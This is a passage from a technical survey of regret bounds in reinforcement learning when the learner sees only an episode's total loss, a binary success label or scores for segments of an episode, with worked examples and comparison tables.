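Lancewicki and Mansour instead use policy optimisation, which is closer to the algorithms practitioners use, such as PPO. The agent stores a probability for every action in every state at every step, and adjusts these probabilities slightly after each episode.

The analysis begins with the value difference lemma, an older result about two policies, π and π′. Let V be a policy's expected total loss, and let Q_h(s, a) be the loss that π expects from step h onwards after taking action a in state s. Let μ′_h(s) be the probability that π′ is in state s at step h. Then

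V(π) − V(π′) = Σ μ′_h(s) × [π_h(a|s) − π′_h(a|s)] × Q_h(s, a),

where the sum runs over all steps, states and actions. If π′ is the best fixed policy, its visit probabilities don't change from episode to episode. The regret therefore splits into a separate bandit problem for each state and step, in which the options are the actions and the losses are the values of Q. An agent that does well in each of these small problems has low regret overall.

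Q counts only the loss from step h onwards, and you can't tell from a total score how much of the loss came from those steps. Lancewicki and Mansour therefore replace Q with U, where U_h(s, a) is the expected loss of the whole episode, given that the agent visits s at step h and takes action a there.

The lemma remains true with U in place of Q. U minus Q is the expected loss before step h, given that the agent reaches s at that step. The policy chooses its action using only the current state and step, so the action gives no further information about what happened earlier, and U minus Q is the same for every action. The lemma multiplies this difference by π_h(a|s) − π′_h(a|s), which sums to zero over the actions because both sets of probabilities sum to 1.

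The lemma also holds for rewards, so we can illustrate it with the delivery robot. Let π be "always go fast", with a value of 1.75, and let π′ be the best policy, with a value of 2.3. They differ only in round 2, where π′ goes slow.

| Battery in round 2 | Action | Q: reward from round 2 onwards | U: reward over the whole shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Fast | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Full | Slow | 1.6 | 2.6 |
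| Flat | Fast | 0 | 1 |
| Flat | Slow | 1 | 2 |

The best policy starts round 2 with a full battery half the time. With Q, the lemma gives 0.5 × (1.5 − 1.6) + 0.5 × (0 − 1) = −0.55, which equals 1.75 − 2.3. With U, it gives 0.5 × (2.5 − 2.6) + 0.5 × (1 − 2), which is also −0.55.

### Estimating U and exploring

After each episode, the agent estimates U by importance weighting. For each pair it visited, it divides the total loss L by μ_h(s, a) + γ, where μ_h(s, a) is the probability that its policy visits the pair at that step and γ is a small constant of order 1/√K. For every other pair, the estimate is zero. If γ were zero, a pair that the agent visits in a tenth of episodes would get an estimate of 70 when the agent visits it in an episode with a loss of 7. Adding γ prevents estimates from exceeding H/γ and makes them slightly too low on average, which encourages exploration.

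The agent then multiplies the probability of each action by exp(−η(Û − B)) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here Û is the estimate, η is the learning rate and B is an exploration bonus.

The bonus is necessary because the regret weights each state by how often the best policy visits it, while the noise in the estimate depends on how often the current policy does. A state that the best policy visits in half of all episodes and the current policy in one in a thousand would contribute enormous errors. So the agent gives each state a bonus, b, that is larger the less often it goes there:

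b_h(s) = Σ 3γH π_h(a|s) / (μ_h(s, a) + γ), summed over the actions.

B is the total bonus the agent expects to collect from the current step onwards, so it also favours actions that lead to rarely visited states later in the episode. Applying the value difference lemma to the bonuses gives the bonus that the current policy collects minus the bonus that the best policy would collect. The second term cancels the troublesome errors. The first is at most 3γH²SA per episode, because a policy can't collect much bonus from states it rarely visits.

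With γ = 2ηH, the main terms in the regret are H/η, which comes from learning slowly, and ηH³SAK, which comes from noise. Setting η to about 1/(H√(SAK)) balances them at H²√(SAK) each. The full bound is H²√(SAK) + H³√K, up to logarithms, and the first term is larger if SA is at least H².

When the transitions are unknown, the agent divides by the highest visit probability consistent with its data and adds a second bonus for uncertainty about the transitions. The regret bound is then H³S√(AK) + H⁴S³A, whose leading term is smaller than the distorted-bandit method's by a factor of H²S⁵A². With 100 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, the bound drops below HK after about 26 trillion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is still impractical, but far fewer than the 10⁴⁵ episodes for the distorted-bandit method.

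### The price of one factor of H

When the transitions are known, no algorithm can have worst-case regret lower than H²√(SAK), up to logarithmic factors. The proof builds on *Tight Bounds for Bandit Combinatorial Optimization* (Cohen, Hazan and Koren, 2017), which studies a learner that plays H bandit problems at once. In each round, the learner picks one of A arms in every problem and sees only the sum of the H losses.

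In their hard example, one arm in each problem has a slightly lower loss than the others. Each round, the environment draws one random number and adds it to the loss of every arm in every problem. Because all H losses move together, the variance of their sum is of order H² instead of H, as with the grader who reports only 0 or H. This raises the lower bound from H^1.5 √(AK) to H²√(AK) and disproves Audibert, Bubeck and Lugosi's conjecture that the smaller rate was correct.

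This example would be easy for a learner that saw each loss separately, because it could cancel the shared noise by comparing two problems within the same round. Lancewicki and Mansour extend the example to S states. The first step of each episode sends the agent to a random state, where it stays, and each state has its own set of slot machines. The agent visits each state in about K/S episodes and loses about H²√(AK/S) there, which adds up to about H²√(SAK) over all S states.

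With per-step losses and known transitions, the optimal regret is H√(SAK), which Zimin and Neu achieved in 2013. So seeing only the total loss of each episode multiplies the regret by H. To get the same average regret per episode, the learner needs H² times as many episodes, or 10,000 times as many when H = 100.

This disadvantage can arise without an adversary. In Cohen, Hazan and Koren's example, the noise comes from the same distribution every round, so the average losses never change. The problem is hard because the steps share this noise. An examiner whose mood raises or lowers every mark in an episode by the same amount would have this effect.

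### Unknown transitions leave a gap

When the agent must also learn the transitions, nobody knows the optimal regret for either kind of feedback.

| | Per-step losses | Total loss only |
|---|---|---|
| Known transitions, optimal rate | H√(SAK) | H²√(SAK) |
| Unknown transitions, best guarantee | H²S√(AK) | H³S√(AK) |
| Unknown transitions, lower bound | √(SAH³K) | H²√(SAK) |

The guarantee for per-step losses comes from Jin and colleagues, who write it as H times the number of states times √(AK) because they count states in layers. The lower bound is the benchmark that Darwiche Domingues and colleagues prove. It first appeared in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018), as H√(SAT) with T = KH. Lancewicki and Mansour quote it as H³S√(AK), which looks like a misprint because it exceeds the upper bound of H²S√(AK) they give in the same sentence.

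The two guarantees differ by a factor of H and the two lower bounds by a factor of √H, but neither ratio measures the actual increase in regret from seeing only totals. The results in the table are consistent with anything from no increase to a factor of H^1.5 √S. They do show that totals are harder to learn from when losses change. With independent noise and fixed averages, Zhang and colleagues achieve regret of √(SAH³K), which is smaller than the lower bound for changing losses by a factor of √H.

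By November 2026 there was still no better bound for totals. Schlisselberg, Cohen and Mansour (2026), in *Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs*, list those of Lancewicki and Mansour as the best available. (They quote them next to bounds that use layered states without converting them, which makes the bound for unknown transitions look worse than the matching one for per-step losses. In the same notation, the two are equal.)

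Before the work of Schlisselberg and colleagues, policy optimisation with known transitions had a guarantee of H²√(SAK) even for per-step losses, so seeing each step gave it no proven advantage. They reduce the per-step guarantee to √(SAH³K) with a bonus based on how much Q varies between actions, instead of on how large Q is. No such improvement is possible for totals with known transitions, because H²√(SAK) is already the lower bound.

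### One algorithm for random and adversarial losses

An algorithm designed for adversarial losses may have higher regret than necessary when losses are random. *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs* (Ito, Jamieson and colleagues, 2025) gives algorithms that handle both cases without being told which one applies. With known transitions, their regret grows like log K if each episode's losses come from one fixed distribution, and like √K if an adversary chooses them.

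They take their loss estimate from work on finding the shortest path through a network when the learner sees only the total length of each route. In *Efficient Near-Optimal Algorithm for Online Shortest Paths in Directed Acyclic Graphs*, Maiti, Fan and colleagues (2025) have the learner estimate the average total over all routes that use a given link, and over all routes that pass through a given junction. Adding the averages for a route's links and subtracting the averages for the junctions between them gives the length of that route, because the costs before and after each link cancel out.

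For an agent with states and actions, the estimate becomes

c × (1 if the agent took action a in s, divided by the probability of doing so − 1 if it visited s, divided by the probability of visiting it),

where c is the total loss. Its average is Q minus the average of Q over the policy's actions in that state. This is the U-function again, with the part that doesn't depend on the action subtracted out.

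The subtraction reduces the noise in the estimate. When totals lie between 0 and 1, the average square of the estimate is at most (1 − π(a|s)) divided by the probability of visiting the pair. As the agent becomes sure of an action, π(a|s) approaches 1 and the noise disappears, which is why the agent's regret can level off when one policy is clearly best.

How quickly the regret levels off depends on the gaps Δ(s, a), the extra loss from taking action a in state s once and then acting optimally. With known transitions and random losses, the regret is at most about the sum of log K / Δ(s, a) over all suboptimal state-action pairs. The lower bound has the same sum, restricted to states that an optimal policy can reach.

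In the earlier example of 100 left-or-right choices with an all-or-nothing grader, the gap of 0.2 at each step becomes 0.002 in units where the whole episode is worth 1. The sum is 50,000 log K, or 5 million log K in the original units. An agent that got feedback at every step would face 100 ordinary two-armed bandits with gaps of 0.2, and its regret would be about 500 log K. The ratio is again H², or 10,000. The logarithmic bound drops below the worst-case bound of H²√(SAK) only after about 38 million episodes, ignoring constants.

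If the losses are adversarial, the algorithm's expected regret with known transitions is of order H²√(SAK) once K is large. Lancewicki and Mansour needed SA to be at least H² for this rate. Ito and colleagues remove that condition and also allow the reported score to be any random number between 0 and 1 whose average is the total, including a pass-or-fail label. In this worst case, replacing an exact total with a single random bit therefore makes learning harder by at most a constant factor.

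When the transitions are unknown, the regret under random losses is of order log²K, with a larger polynomial in S, A and H. Under adversarial losses, the bound is H³S√(AK) + H^2.5 SA√K, which matches Lancewicki and Mansour's unless there are more actions than steps in an episode. If an adversary distorts random losses by a total of C, the regret is about U + √(UC), where U is the regret without the distortion.

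### Beyond a table of states

All these algorithms store a number for each state, so they can't handle very large problems. A common workaround is to assume a linear Markov decision process, in which d known features describe each state-action pair and the transitions and losses are linear in those features. Lancewicki and Mansour point out that their method doesn't extend easily to this setting, because U isn't linear in the features.

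Liu, Wei and Zhou (2026) instead return to the linear bandit in *A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs*. They describe each policy by the average features it produces at each step, a list of dH numbers. The agent doesn't know which lists are achievable, so it starts with a larger set that contains them all and picks target lists from it. For each target, a search finds either a mixture of policies that roughly produces it or a boundary that separates it from every achievable list. In the second case, the agent removes the part of the set on the target's side of the boundary and tries again.

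This gives a regret of d⁵H^4.5 √K in polynomial time, using only the total loss of each episode. Earlier efficient algorithms for this problem had a regret that grew like K^(3/4), even when the agent saw the loss at every step.

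## One success-or-failure label per episode

Every method so far assumes that the score equals, on average, the sum of the step rewards. A success-or-failure label may not fit this assumption. On a pass-or-fail exam, for example, ten more correct answers may turn a likely fail into a likely pass, while another ten hardly change the chance of passing. Efroni and colleagues left open how an agent could learn from a score that depends nonlinearly on a total. Chatterji and colleagues answered the question for labels that follow the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve commonly used for yes-or-no outcomes.

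### The logistic label model

In this model, a list of d known features, φ(τ), describes each trajectory τ. The features can be a table with one entry for each combination of state, action and step, in which case d = SAH, or a shorter summary of the episode. The agent doesn't know the weights w that turn the features into a score, z = w·φ(τ). At the end of the episode it receives a label, which is "success" with probability

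μ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The score z is the log-odds of success. A score of 0 means a 50 per cent chance, 2 means 88 per cent and −2 means 12 per cent. The feature vector has norm at most 1 and the weight vector has norm at most B, which the agent knows, so z lies between −B and B. The agent sees its trajectory but has to learn the transitions.

The agent's goal is to succeed as often as possible, so the value of a policy is the average of μ(z) over its trajectories, and regret is the expected number of successes lost by not following the best policy. A policy that maximises this average may not maximise the average of z.

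### Why the best policy may need a memory

With ordinary rewards, the best action depends only on the current state and step, but with a logistic label it can also depend on what happened earlier in the episode.

Suppose that in step 1 luck alone sets the score to 2 or −2, with even odds, and that the agent then arrives in the same state either way. In step 2 it can play safe, which leaves the score unchanged, or gamble, which adds or subtracts 3 with even odds. (In the formal model, scores depend on states and actions, so the result of the gamble would appear in a third step where the agent has nothing to decide.)

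| Score after step 1 | Chance of success if it plays safe | Chance of success if it gambles |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.1% | 63.1% |
| −2 | 11.9% | 36.9% |

An agent that remembers step 1 can play safe when it is ahead and gamble when it is behind, which succeeds 62.5 per cent of the time. An agent that sees only the current state can't tell whether it is ahead or behind, so it succeeds 50 per cent of the time whether it always plays safe, always gambles or mixes the two. Both actions leave the average score at zero, so an agent that maximizes average score has no reason to prefer either.

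In this example the agent only has to remember its running total, because the score is a sum over steps. The same holds for risk-sensitive agents, whose objective is also a nonlinear function of the total. *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that there is an optimal policy that uses only the current state and the reward collected so far. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes the standard remedy of adding the running total to the state and giving the whole reward at the last step.

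If the features can depend on the trajectory in any way, a running total may not be enough. Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, give an example in which the agent must take one action until a certain state appears and a different action from then on. By step 3, an agent without memory may be unable to tell whether that state has appeared, so its average reward is at most 3/4, whereas an agent with memory earns 1.

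### The algorithm

Chatterji and colleagues adapt UCBVI, the optimistic algorithm for per-step rewards. In each episode, their agent does the following:

1. It estimates the weights by regularised logistic regression. The estimate ŵ minimises the sum of −log(the probability that the model gave to the observed label) over past episodes, plus half the squared length of w.
2. It adds a confidence width to the predicted chance of success for each possible trajectory, and caps the result at 1. The width is √κ × β × √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ), where Σ is κI plus the sum of φφᵀ over past episodes. As with least squares, it is small for combinations of features that the agent has often seen. The factor β is of order d³ + B^1.5, up to logarithms, and κ measures how flat the logistic curve can get.
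3. It adds a transition bonus for each step, of about √((H + S)/N) for a state-action pair that it has visited N times.
4. It follows the policy that has the highest average optimistic score under its estimate of the transitions. This policy may use the whole history of the episode.

The transition bonus is larger than with per-step rewards because the value of reaching a state depends on how the agent got there. The error bound must hold for all of the roughly (SA)ᴴ possible histories at once. The logarithm of that number is about H log(SA), which is why there is an H under the square root.

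Up to logarithms, the regret after K episodes is at most

[H√((H + S)SA) + H² + √(κd) × (d³ + B^1.5)] × √K + (H + S)HSA.

The first two terms in the square brackets come from learning the transitions. The per-step benchmark is √(SAK) when an episode's total reward is at most 1, so the first term is H√(H + S) times larger, or about 1,400 times larger with 100 states and 100 steps. The final term, outside the brackets, doesn't grow with K.

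The third term in the brackets comes from learning the weights. It is the confidence width added up over K episodes, which turns √κ × β into √κ × β × √(dK). This term grows as d^3.5. With a full table of 100 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, d is 100,000 and d^3.5 is about 10^17.5. Regret can't exceed K, since an agent can lose at most one success per episode, so the bound is only informative once it drops below K, which takes about κ × 10³⁵ episodes. The theorem therefore shows that learning is possible at a rate of √K, but its guarantee has no practical use for a table of that size.

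### What κ measures

The quantity κ is the largest value of 1/μ′(z) over all trajectories and all weights the agent considers possible. Here μ′(z) is the slope of the logistic curve, which equals p(1 − p), where p = μ(z) is the chance of success. This is also the variance of the label. So κ is large when some trajectory is almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail under some of those weights.

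In terms of the score, 1/μ′(z) = eᶻ + 2 + e⁻ᶻ. Chatterji and colleagues give the bound κ ≤ exp(B), but the exact maximum is slightly larger:

| B | Chance of success when z = B | exp(B) | Largest κ | √κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.1% | 7.4 | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 148.4 | 150.4 | 12.3 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,026 | 22,028 | 148.4 |

Raising B from 2 to 10 therefore multiplies the √κ factor in the regret bound by 48 and the number of episodes needed for a given average regret by about 2,300.

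Large values of κ are common in practice. *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Faury, Abeille and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of online advertising, where a user may click on one advert in a thousand, which makes κ about 1,000. In general, if the agent's worst policies succeed with a small probability p, κ is at least about 1/p.

Long episodes make the problem worse. If each of H steps can shift the log-odds by up to r, the score can reach Hr, and κ is then about exp(Hr). With 100 steps and r = 0.1, κ is about 22,000. The formal definition can make κ even larger, because it covers every weight list of length up to B, including many that would give scores far beyond Hr. Keeping the length of a table's feature list at 1 requires dividing the features by √H and multiplying the weights by √H. The weight list can then be as long as rH√(SA). In the same example, with 100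 states and 10 actions, that length is 316, although no real score exceeds 10.

### Making the planning tractable

Step 4 of the algorithm may be impossible to carry out. With S = 100 states, A = 10 actions and H = 100 steps, there are about 10³⁰⁰ possible histories, and a policy must specify an action for each one. Kausik and colleagues put the number of policies at about A to the power (SA)ᴴ, which is doubly exponential in H. Planning backwards doesn't help in general, because neither the score nor the confidence width has to be a sum over steps.

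Chatterji and colleagues therefore add two assumptions. The first is that the features are sum-decomposable, meaning that φ(τ) is a sum of features of the individual steps. The score is then a running total, as in the gambling example, and the agent can plan backwards over states and totals instead of whole histories.

The agent replaces the confidence width, which still isn't a sum over steps, with the sum of the separate steps' widths. The sum is never smaller than the original width, so the estimates stay optimistic, but it can be much larger. If two features always occur together, like the robot's compulsory departure and return, their separate widths never shrink, even when the agent can predict their joint effect perfectly.

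The second assumption, explorability, rules this out. Different steps must have features at right angles to each other, and for every direction in feature space, some policy must produce features whose average component in that direction is at least ω. The agent first looks for the direction it has explored least and uses it as an artificial per-step reward, which any standard algorithm can maximise. It repeats this until it has a mixture of policies that covers every direction. Later, it plays this mixture in episode t with probability 1/t^(1/3) and its optimistic policy otherwise.

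Explorability is a strong condition, and the paper's first example of features, the full table, violates it. Every trajectory uses exactly one table entry for step 1 and one for step 2, so a direction that weights every step-1 entry by +1 and every step-2 entry by −1 gives zero under every policy. For the same reason, adding a constant to every step-1 reward and subtracting it from every step-2 reward leaves the total scores unchanged, so those scores can't determine how reward is divided between the steps. The condition can hold when each step has its own features and the agent can both raise and lower each of them.

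Under both assumptions, the agent can find a nearly optimal plan in polynomial time. It tracks three running totals (the score, the confidence width and the transition bonus), rounds each to a fine grid, and stores the best action for every combination of rounded totals. The polynomial is large even for the three-round delivery robot, where planning to within 0.1 would take at least 6,480 grid points per total, or about 270 billion combinations for each battery state.

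The main term in the regret is now (√(κH) × d/ω) × (d³ + B^1.5) × K^(2/3). The exploring episodes alone contribute regret that grows as K^(2/3), because the probabilities 1/t^(1/3) add up to about 1.5 K^(2/3). At this rate, halving the average regret takes eight times as many episodes, compared with four times at the general algorithm's √K rate.

### The experiment

In the paper's only experiment, which tests neither algorithm, Chatterji and colleagues used REINFORCE, the policy-gradient method, to train a small neural network to walk to a goal on a 10 × 15 grid. The start and goal were random. Each episode had 30 steps, and the agent received a 1 if it spent the last three steps at the goal or next to it, and a 0 otherwise. Each update used 30 episodes. The success rate, averaged over 40 runs, rose during training, and the trained agent walked to the goal.

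This experiment shows that a simple method can learn from one bit per episode when random walks sometimes succeed. It doesn't show how much richer feedback would have helped, because no agent received any. It also doesn't test the need for memory, because the network received only the positions of the agent and the goal, which are enough to walk to the goal and stay there.

### Linear and saturating labels

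How much information a binary label loses compared with an episode's total reward depends on how the probability of success varies with that total. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), in which a user compares two trajectories, defines linear and logistic versions of this relationship and assumes the linear one in its theory.

Suppose an agent can earn up to 20 points per episode and succeeds with a probability equal to its total divided by 20. This is the all-or-nothing grader again, and the algorithm of Ito and co-authors handles it. Each extra point raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points, however many points the agent already has. Maximising the chance of success is therefore the same as maximising expected points, so the agent doesn't need to remember how many points it has earned.

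A logistic label behaves like this only in the middle of its range. Suppose an agent tries two actions equally often, and the better one raises the log-odds of success by 1. The table shows how many episodes the agent needs before the difference in success rates is four times its standard error.

| Log-odds with the worse action | Success rate, worse action | Success rate, better action | Episodes needed |
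|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 270 |
| −5 | 0.67% | 1.8% | 6,100 |
| −10 | 0.0045% | 0.012% | 890,000 |

With the linear label, telling apart two actions that differ by one point takes at most 6,400 episodes. With the logistic label, an agent that starts at −10 takes about 22,000 episodes to reach its first success and learns almost nothing from the failures before it. Similarly, an agent that starts at +10 takes about 22,000 episodes to reach its first failure and learns almost nothing from the successes before it.

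How much these wasted episodes matter depends on the goal. Near a given point on the curve, K episodes let us estimate the score to within about √(κ/K), so regret measured in lost score adds up to about √(κK). But where the curve is flat, a small loss in score lowers the chance of success by only 1/κ times that loss, so regret measured in lost successes is about √(K/κ). A flatter curve therefore increases regret in score and reduces regret in successes.

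*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* uses the first goal. Its agent treats the label as evidence about hidden step rewards and tries to maximise their sum, so it needs no memory and can plan with standard methods. Its regret grows like √K without an explorability assumption, but also grows exponentially with the largest total an episode can have, which the paper proves is unavoidable for this goal. Maximising the sum makes sense if the label is a crude report on something valuable in itself, such as a thumbs-up for a comfortable journey. If success is all that matters, it can lead to the wrong policy, as in the gambling example.

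The logistic model also doesn't make every task easy. Kausik and colleagues prove that regret must grow like √(AᴴK) when a task succeeds only if every step is right, as in opening a combination lock. We could describe the lock with one feature per possible combination, which makes d exponential in H, or approximate it with a feature for each digit and a very steep curve, which makes κ exponential in H.

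### Reducing the dependence on κ

Most progress in reducing the dependence on κ has come from work on logistic bandits, which are linear bandits with a binary payoff whose probability follows the logistic curve. In 2010, Filippi and co-authors proved the first regret bound for this problem, and it was proportional to κ. Faury and colleagues reduced this factor to √κ with one algorithm and removed κ from the leading term with another. They observed that earlier proofs combined the steepest slope of the curve with the flattest, although no single point has both.

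Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes (2020), in *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, went further and showed that a flatter success curve can reduce regret. Once the learner mostly plays options close to the best one, its regret grows like d√(K/κ*), where κ* is the inverse of the curve's slope at the best option. They also proved a matching lower bound.

| Algorithm | Regret, up to logarithms | With d = 12, κ = κ* = 150 and a million rounds |
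|---|---|---|
| Filippi and co-authors | κd√K | 1.8 million |
| Faury and colleagues, first | d√(κK) | 147,000 |
| Faury and colleagues, second | d√K + κd² | 34,000 |
| Abeille and colleagues | d√(K/κ*) + at most κd² | 1,000 + at most 22,000 |

The remaining κd² comes from an early phase in which the learner still plays what Abeille and colleagues call detrimental arms. These options are much worse than the best one, and their label is almost always 0, so the learner loses a lot by playing them and finds out little. The phase is short if there are few such options, or if the set of options is a ball. But *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model* (2020) proves that a learner trying to identify the best option sometimes can't avoid an initial phase of order κ. That result is relevant to an agent facing a hard task, where the best policy may succeed half the time (κ* = 4) while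 almost all the others fail.

Later algorithms run faster but still have this early penalty. The algorithm that Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) present in *Generalized Linear Bandits* processes each label once, with constant time and memory per round. *A Simple, Optimal and Efficient Algorithm for Online Exp-Concave Optimization* (2025) gives that algorithm's regret as d√K + κd², up to logarithms. *Learning What to Recommend* (2026) bounds the shortfall of the learner's final recommendation. The leading term of this bound shrinks as κ* grows, but another term is proportional to κ³/K. If κ is 150, κ³/K stays above 1 until K reaches about 3.4 million.

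These results don't carry over directly to agents that act over many steps. A bandit learner chooses a point on the logistic curve, but an agent chooses a policy, whose trajectories may be spread over both the flat and steep parts. *Bellman-Centric Learning* (2026) notes that the regret guarantees for such bandits don't account for how current actions affect later states. Chatterji and colleagues knew of the bound without κ in its leading term, but they built on a different analysis because the weight estimate it uses is easier to compute. This left a factor of √κ in their own bound.

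For the multi-step problem, Kausik and colleagues give a regret of about (S√(HA) + d)√K when the label depends on d features. This improves greatly on d^3.5 and doesn't include κ. However, they assume that the inverse of the curve has a bounded slope, and for a logistic label that bound is κ. They measure regret in lost reward, so if the reward is the score z, the exponential lower bound for that goal applies, and the exponential factor must be hidden in the constants. Their method also has to search over history-dependent policies.

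Asking the grader to compare two episodes, rather than label each one, may help more than a better analysis. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that the grader prefers one episode to the other is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. Two excellent episodes can therefore still produce an informative label if they are about equally good. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) pursues this idea for language models, aiming to remove the exponential dependence on the largest reward.

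## More detail than one score, and less: scored segments and hidden steps

A grader can score parts of each episode instead of comparing whole episodes. On a car journey, for example, they might rate a junction, a reversing manoeuvre and the parking separately. In other tasks, the learner gets only a total score and never finds out which states it visited. Comparing these types of feedback on the same task shows how much each kind of detail helps the learner.

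### Episodes cut into equal pieces

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* divides each episode of H steps into m equal segments and gives the agent one score per segment. The score is either the sum of the segment's rewards, with independent noise from each step, or a binary label whose probability is a logistic function of the segment's total reward. The average reward for a given state and action lies between −r_max and r_max and is the same at every step. The agent tries to maximise its total reward, even when it receives only labels.

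Liu and colleagues extend this model to problems with d known features, and their bounds show most clearly how the regret depends on m.

### Why extra totals may not help

With sum feedback and known transitions, their matching bounds are d√(HK) for every m, up to logarithmic factors. So in the worst case, an agent that sees the reward of every step does no better than one that sees only the episode's total.

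This is because the noise is independent from step to step. Suppose a change of policy raises the reward at every step by 0.2, and the noise at each step has variance 1. Over 100 steps, the total rises by 20 and its noise has a standard deviation of 10, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 2. If the grader instead scores ten segments of ten steps each, each score rises by only 2 and its noise has a standard deviation of about 3.2, a ratio of 0.63. Combining the ten scores brings the ratio back to 2.

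The same cancellation appears in the lower-bound proof. In the hard problem, each action is a list of d − 1 plus and minus signs, and a hidden list gives the correct signs. Each matching sign adds 1/√(KH) to the step's reward, and each wrong one subtracts the same amount. A score's evidence about a sign is proportional to the squared change in the score's mean, divided by its variance. For a piece of H/m steps, the squared change is at most of order (H/m)²/(KH) and the variance is of order H/m, so the evidence is at most of order 1/(Km). The agent receives Km scores, so its total evidence about each sign stays below a constant for any m, and it gets a constant fraction of the signs wrong. Each wrong sign lowers the reward by about 1/√(KH) per step, so over KH steps the total loss from all the wrong signs is of order d√(HK).

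In the upper bound, the error in E-LinUCB's reward estimates shrinks like √(dH/m), because shorter pieces have less noise. The sum of the widths grows like √(dKm), because there are more pieces. Their product is again d√(HK).

However, extra totals help in some problems. In the earlier left-or-right example, each step has its own unknown reward difference, so the other steps in a piece only add noise. Cutting the episode into m pieces reduces the variance of each estimate from H/n to H/(mn). With 100 choices and 10,000 episodes, using ten pieces reduces the summed error from 10 to 3.2.

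This is consistent with the bounds. In the tabular case, the upper bound is still √(SA) times the lower bound. The left-or-right example has two state-action pairs per step, so SA = 2H and the gap is √(2H), which is large enough to allow for the factor of √H that per-step rewards save. Liu and colleagues' upper and lower bounds match, but in their hard problem every action involves every unknown, so even per-step rewards can't separate the unknowns.

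*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* tested E-LinUCB and LinUCB-Tran on a problem with three states, five actions and 100 steps. The number of segments, m, had little effect on regret, which was almost flat when m was small and fell slightly when m was large. The theory predicts this when all the steps share so few unknown rewards.

### Why extra labels can help a great deal

For binary labels and known transitions, Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound of order

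exp(H·r_max/2m) × d√(Km).

Their upper bound has the same exponential factor but larger polynomial factors. The exponential factor therefore comes from the labels, and no algorithm can remove it.

In the hard problem for this bound, all rewards are close to r_max, so each piece totals about H·r_max/m. When that total is large, the logistic curve is nearly flat, with a slope of about exp(−H·r_max/m). The evidence from one label is roughly the slope times the squared change in the piece's total. With Km labels, the agent can't detect changes smaller than about 1/√(Km × slope). If it misses a change of that size for each of d unknowns in each of Km pieces, it loses about d√(Km/slope) of reward, which is the formula above.

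Suppose H = 20 and r_max = 0.5, so a whole episode can earn up to 10. The last two columns show how much feedback is needed to reach the same average regret per episode, as a multiple of the amount needed with ten pieces.

| Pieces, m | Largest total per piece | exp(10/2m) | exp(10/2m) × √m | Episodes needed | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 148 | 148 | 810 | 81 |
| 2 | 5 | 12.2 | 17.2 | 10.9 | 2.2 |
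| 5 | 2 | 2.7 | 6.1 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 1 | 1 |

Cutting the episode once removes most of the disadvantage. Further cuts help less, because a label is still a random yes-or-no outcome however short the piece is. Shorter pieces carry less signal, and labels, unlike sums, don't also become less noisy. This produces the √m factor and means that too many cuts can do harm.

The formula is smallest at m = H·r_max, which is 10 here, but it approximates the slope. With the exact slope, the fourth column becomes 148, 17.3, 6.9 and 7.1, and labeling all 20 steps gives 9.2. Five pieces are therefore about as good as ten and need fewer labels.

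If graders' time is the main expense, the best number of pieces to score per episode depends on the type of score. With labels, scoring a few pieces per episode takes much less grading in total than scoring each episode as a whole. With sums, splitting episodes doesn't reduce the number needed in the worst case, so ten pieces per episode would require ten times as many scores for the same result.

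### What the experiments with labels measured

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* tested binary labels on a problem with nine states, five actions and 100 steps per episode, dividing each episode into between 1 and 100 segments. Four good states earned 0.5 and four bad states earned −0.5. In every state, one action led to a good state 90 per cent of the time, and the other four did so 10 per cent of the time. Over 30,000 episodes, regret fell rapidly as the number of segments increased, with the steepest change between 1 and 20 segments.

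One label per episode provides little information here, as a simple calculation shows. An agent choosing actions at random would earn about −24 per episode and almost certainly never see a success in 30,000 episodes. If each episode were split into 20 pieces, the agent would earn about −1.2 per piece, and roughly a quarter of its labels would be successes.

Liu and colleagues also report that regret fell substantially as m rose from 1 to 24, but their result is harder to explain. Their episodes had 24 steps with r_max = 0.1, so even a whole episode could earn only 2.4, where the logistic curve isn't very flat. The calculation with the exact slope would favour two pieces, and would make the regret almost three times as high with 24. (The lower-bound theorem doesn't strictly apply, because it requires r_max to be at least 0.5.)

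The algorithm may explain the difference. It uses Thompson sampling, with a formula that makes the random noise much larger for long pieces. The results may therefore reflect this extra noise more than the amount of information in the long pieces' labels.

### Choosing where to cut

Liu and colleagues test whether cutting an episode at natural boundaries works better than cutting it into equal pieces. The agent chooses the number and position of the cuts after it sees its trajectory but before it sees any labels.

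In the regret bound, a piece of ℓ steps contributes exp(ℓ·r_max) + 2 + exp(−ℓ·r_max), so long pieces make up most of the sum. The bound grows with the square root of that sum. With 20 steps and r_max = 0.5, two pieces of ten steps contribute 301 in total, while pieces of 15 and 5 steps contribute 1,824, which makes the bound about 2.5 times as large. For a fixed number of pieces, equal lengths always give the smallest bound.

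The features of the visited states affect the bound only through logarithms, so cutting by features doesn't improve on equal pieces. But the analysis assumes that each piece could contain the largest reward its length allows. An agent that already knew that part of the episode earned almost nothing could leave that part uncut without losing much information, and the bound doesn't account for this. Liu and colleagues leave open whether a different algorithm or analysis could benefit from unequal pieces.

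The experiment doesn't settle the question either. With four or six pieces, equal lengths gave the lowest regret, and regret generally rose as the lengths became more unequal. But every episode was cut at the same steps, so the experiment tested unequal lengths rather than cutting by features.

### Planning when the transitions are unknown
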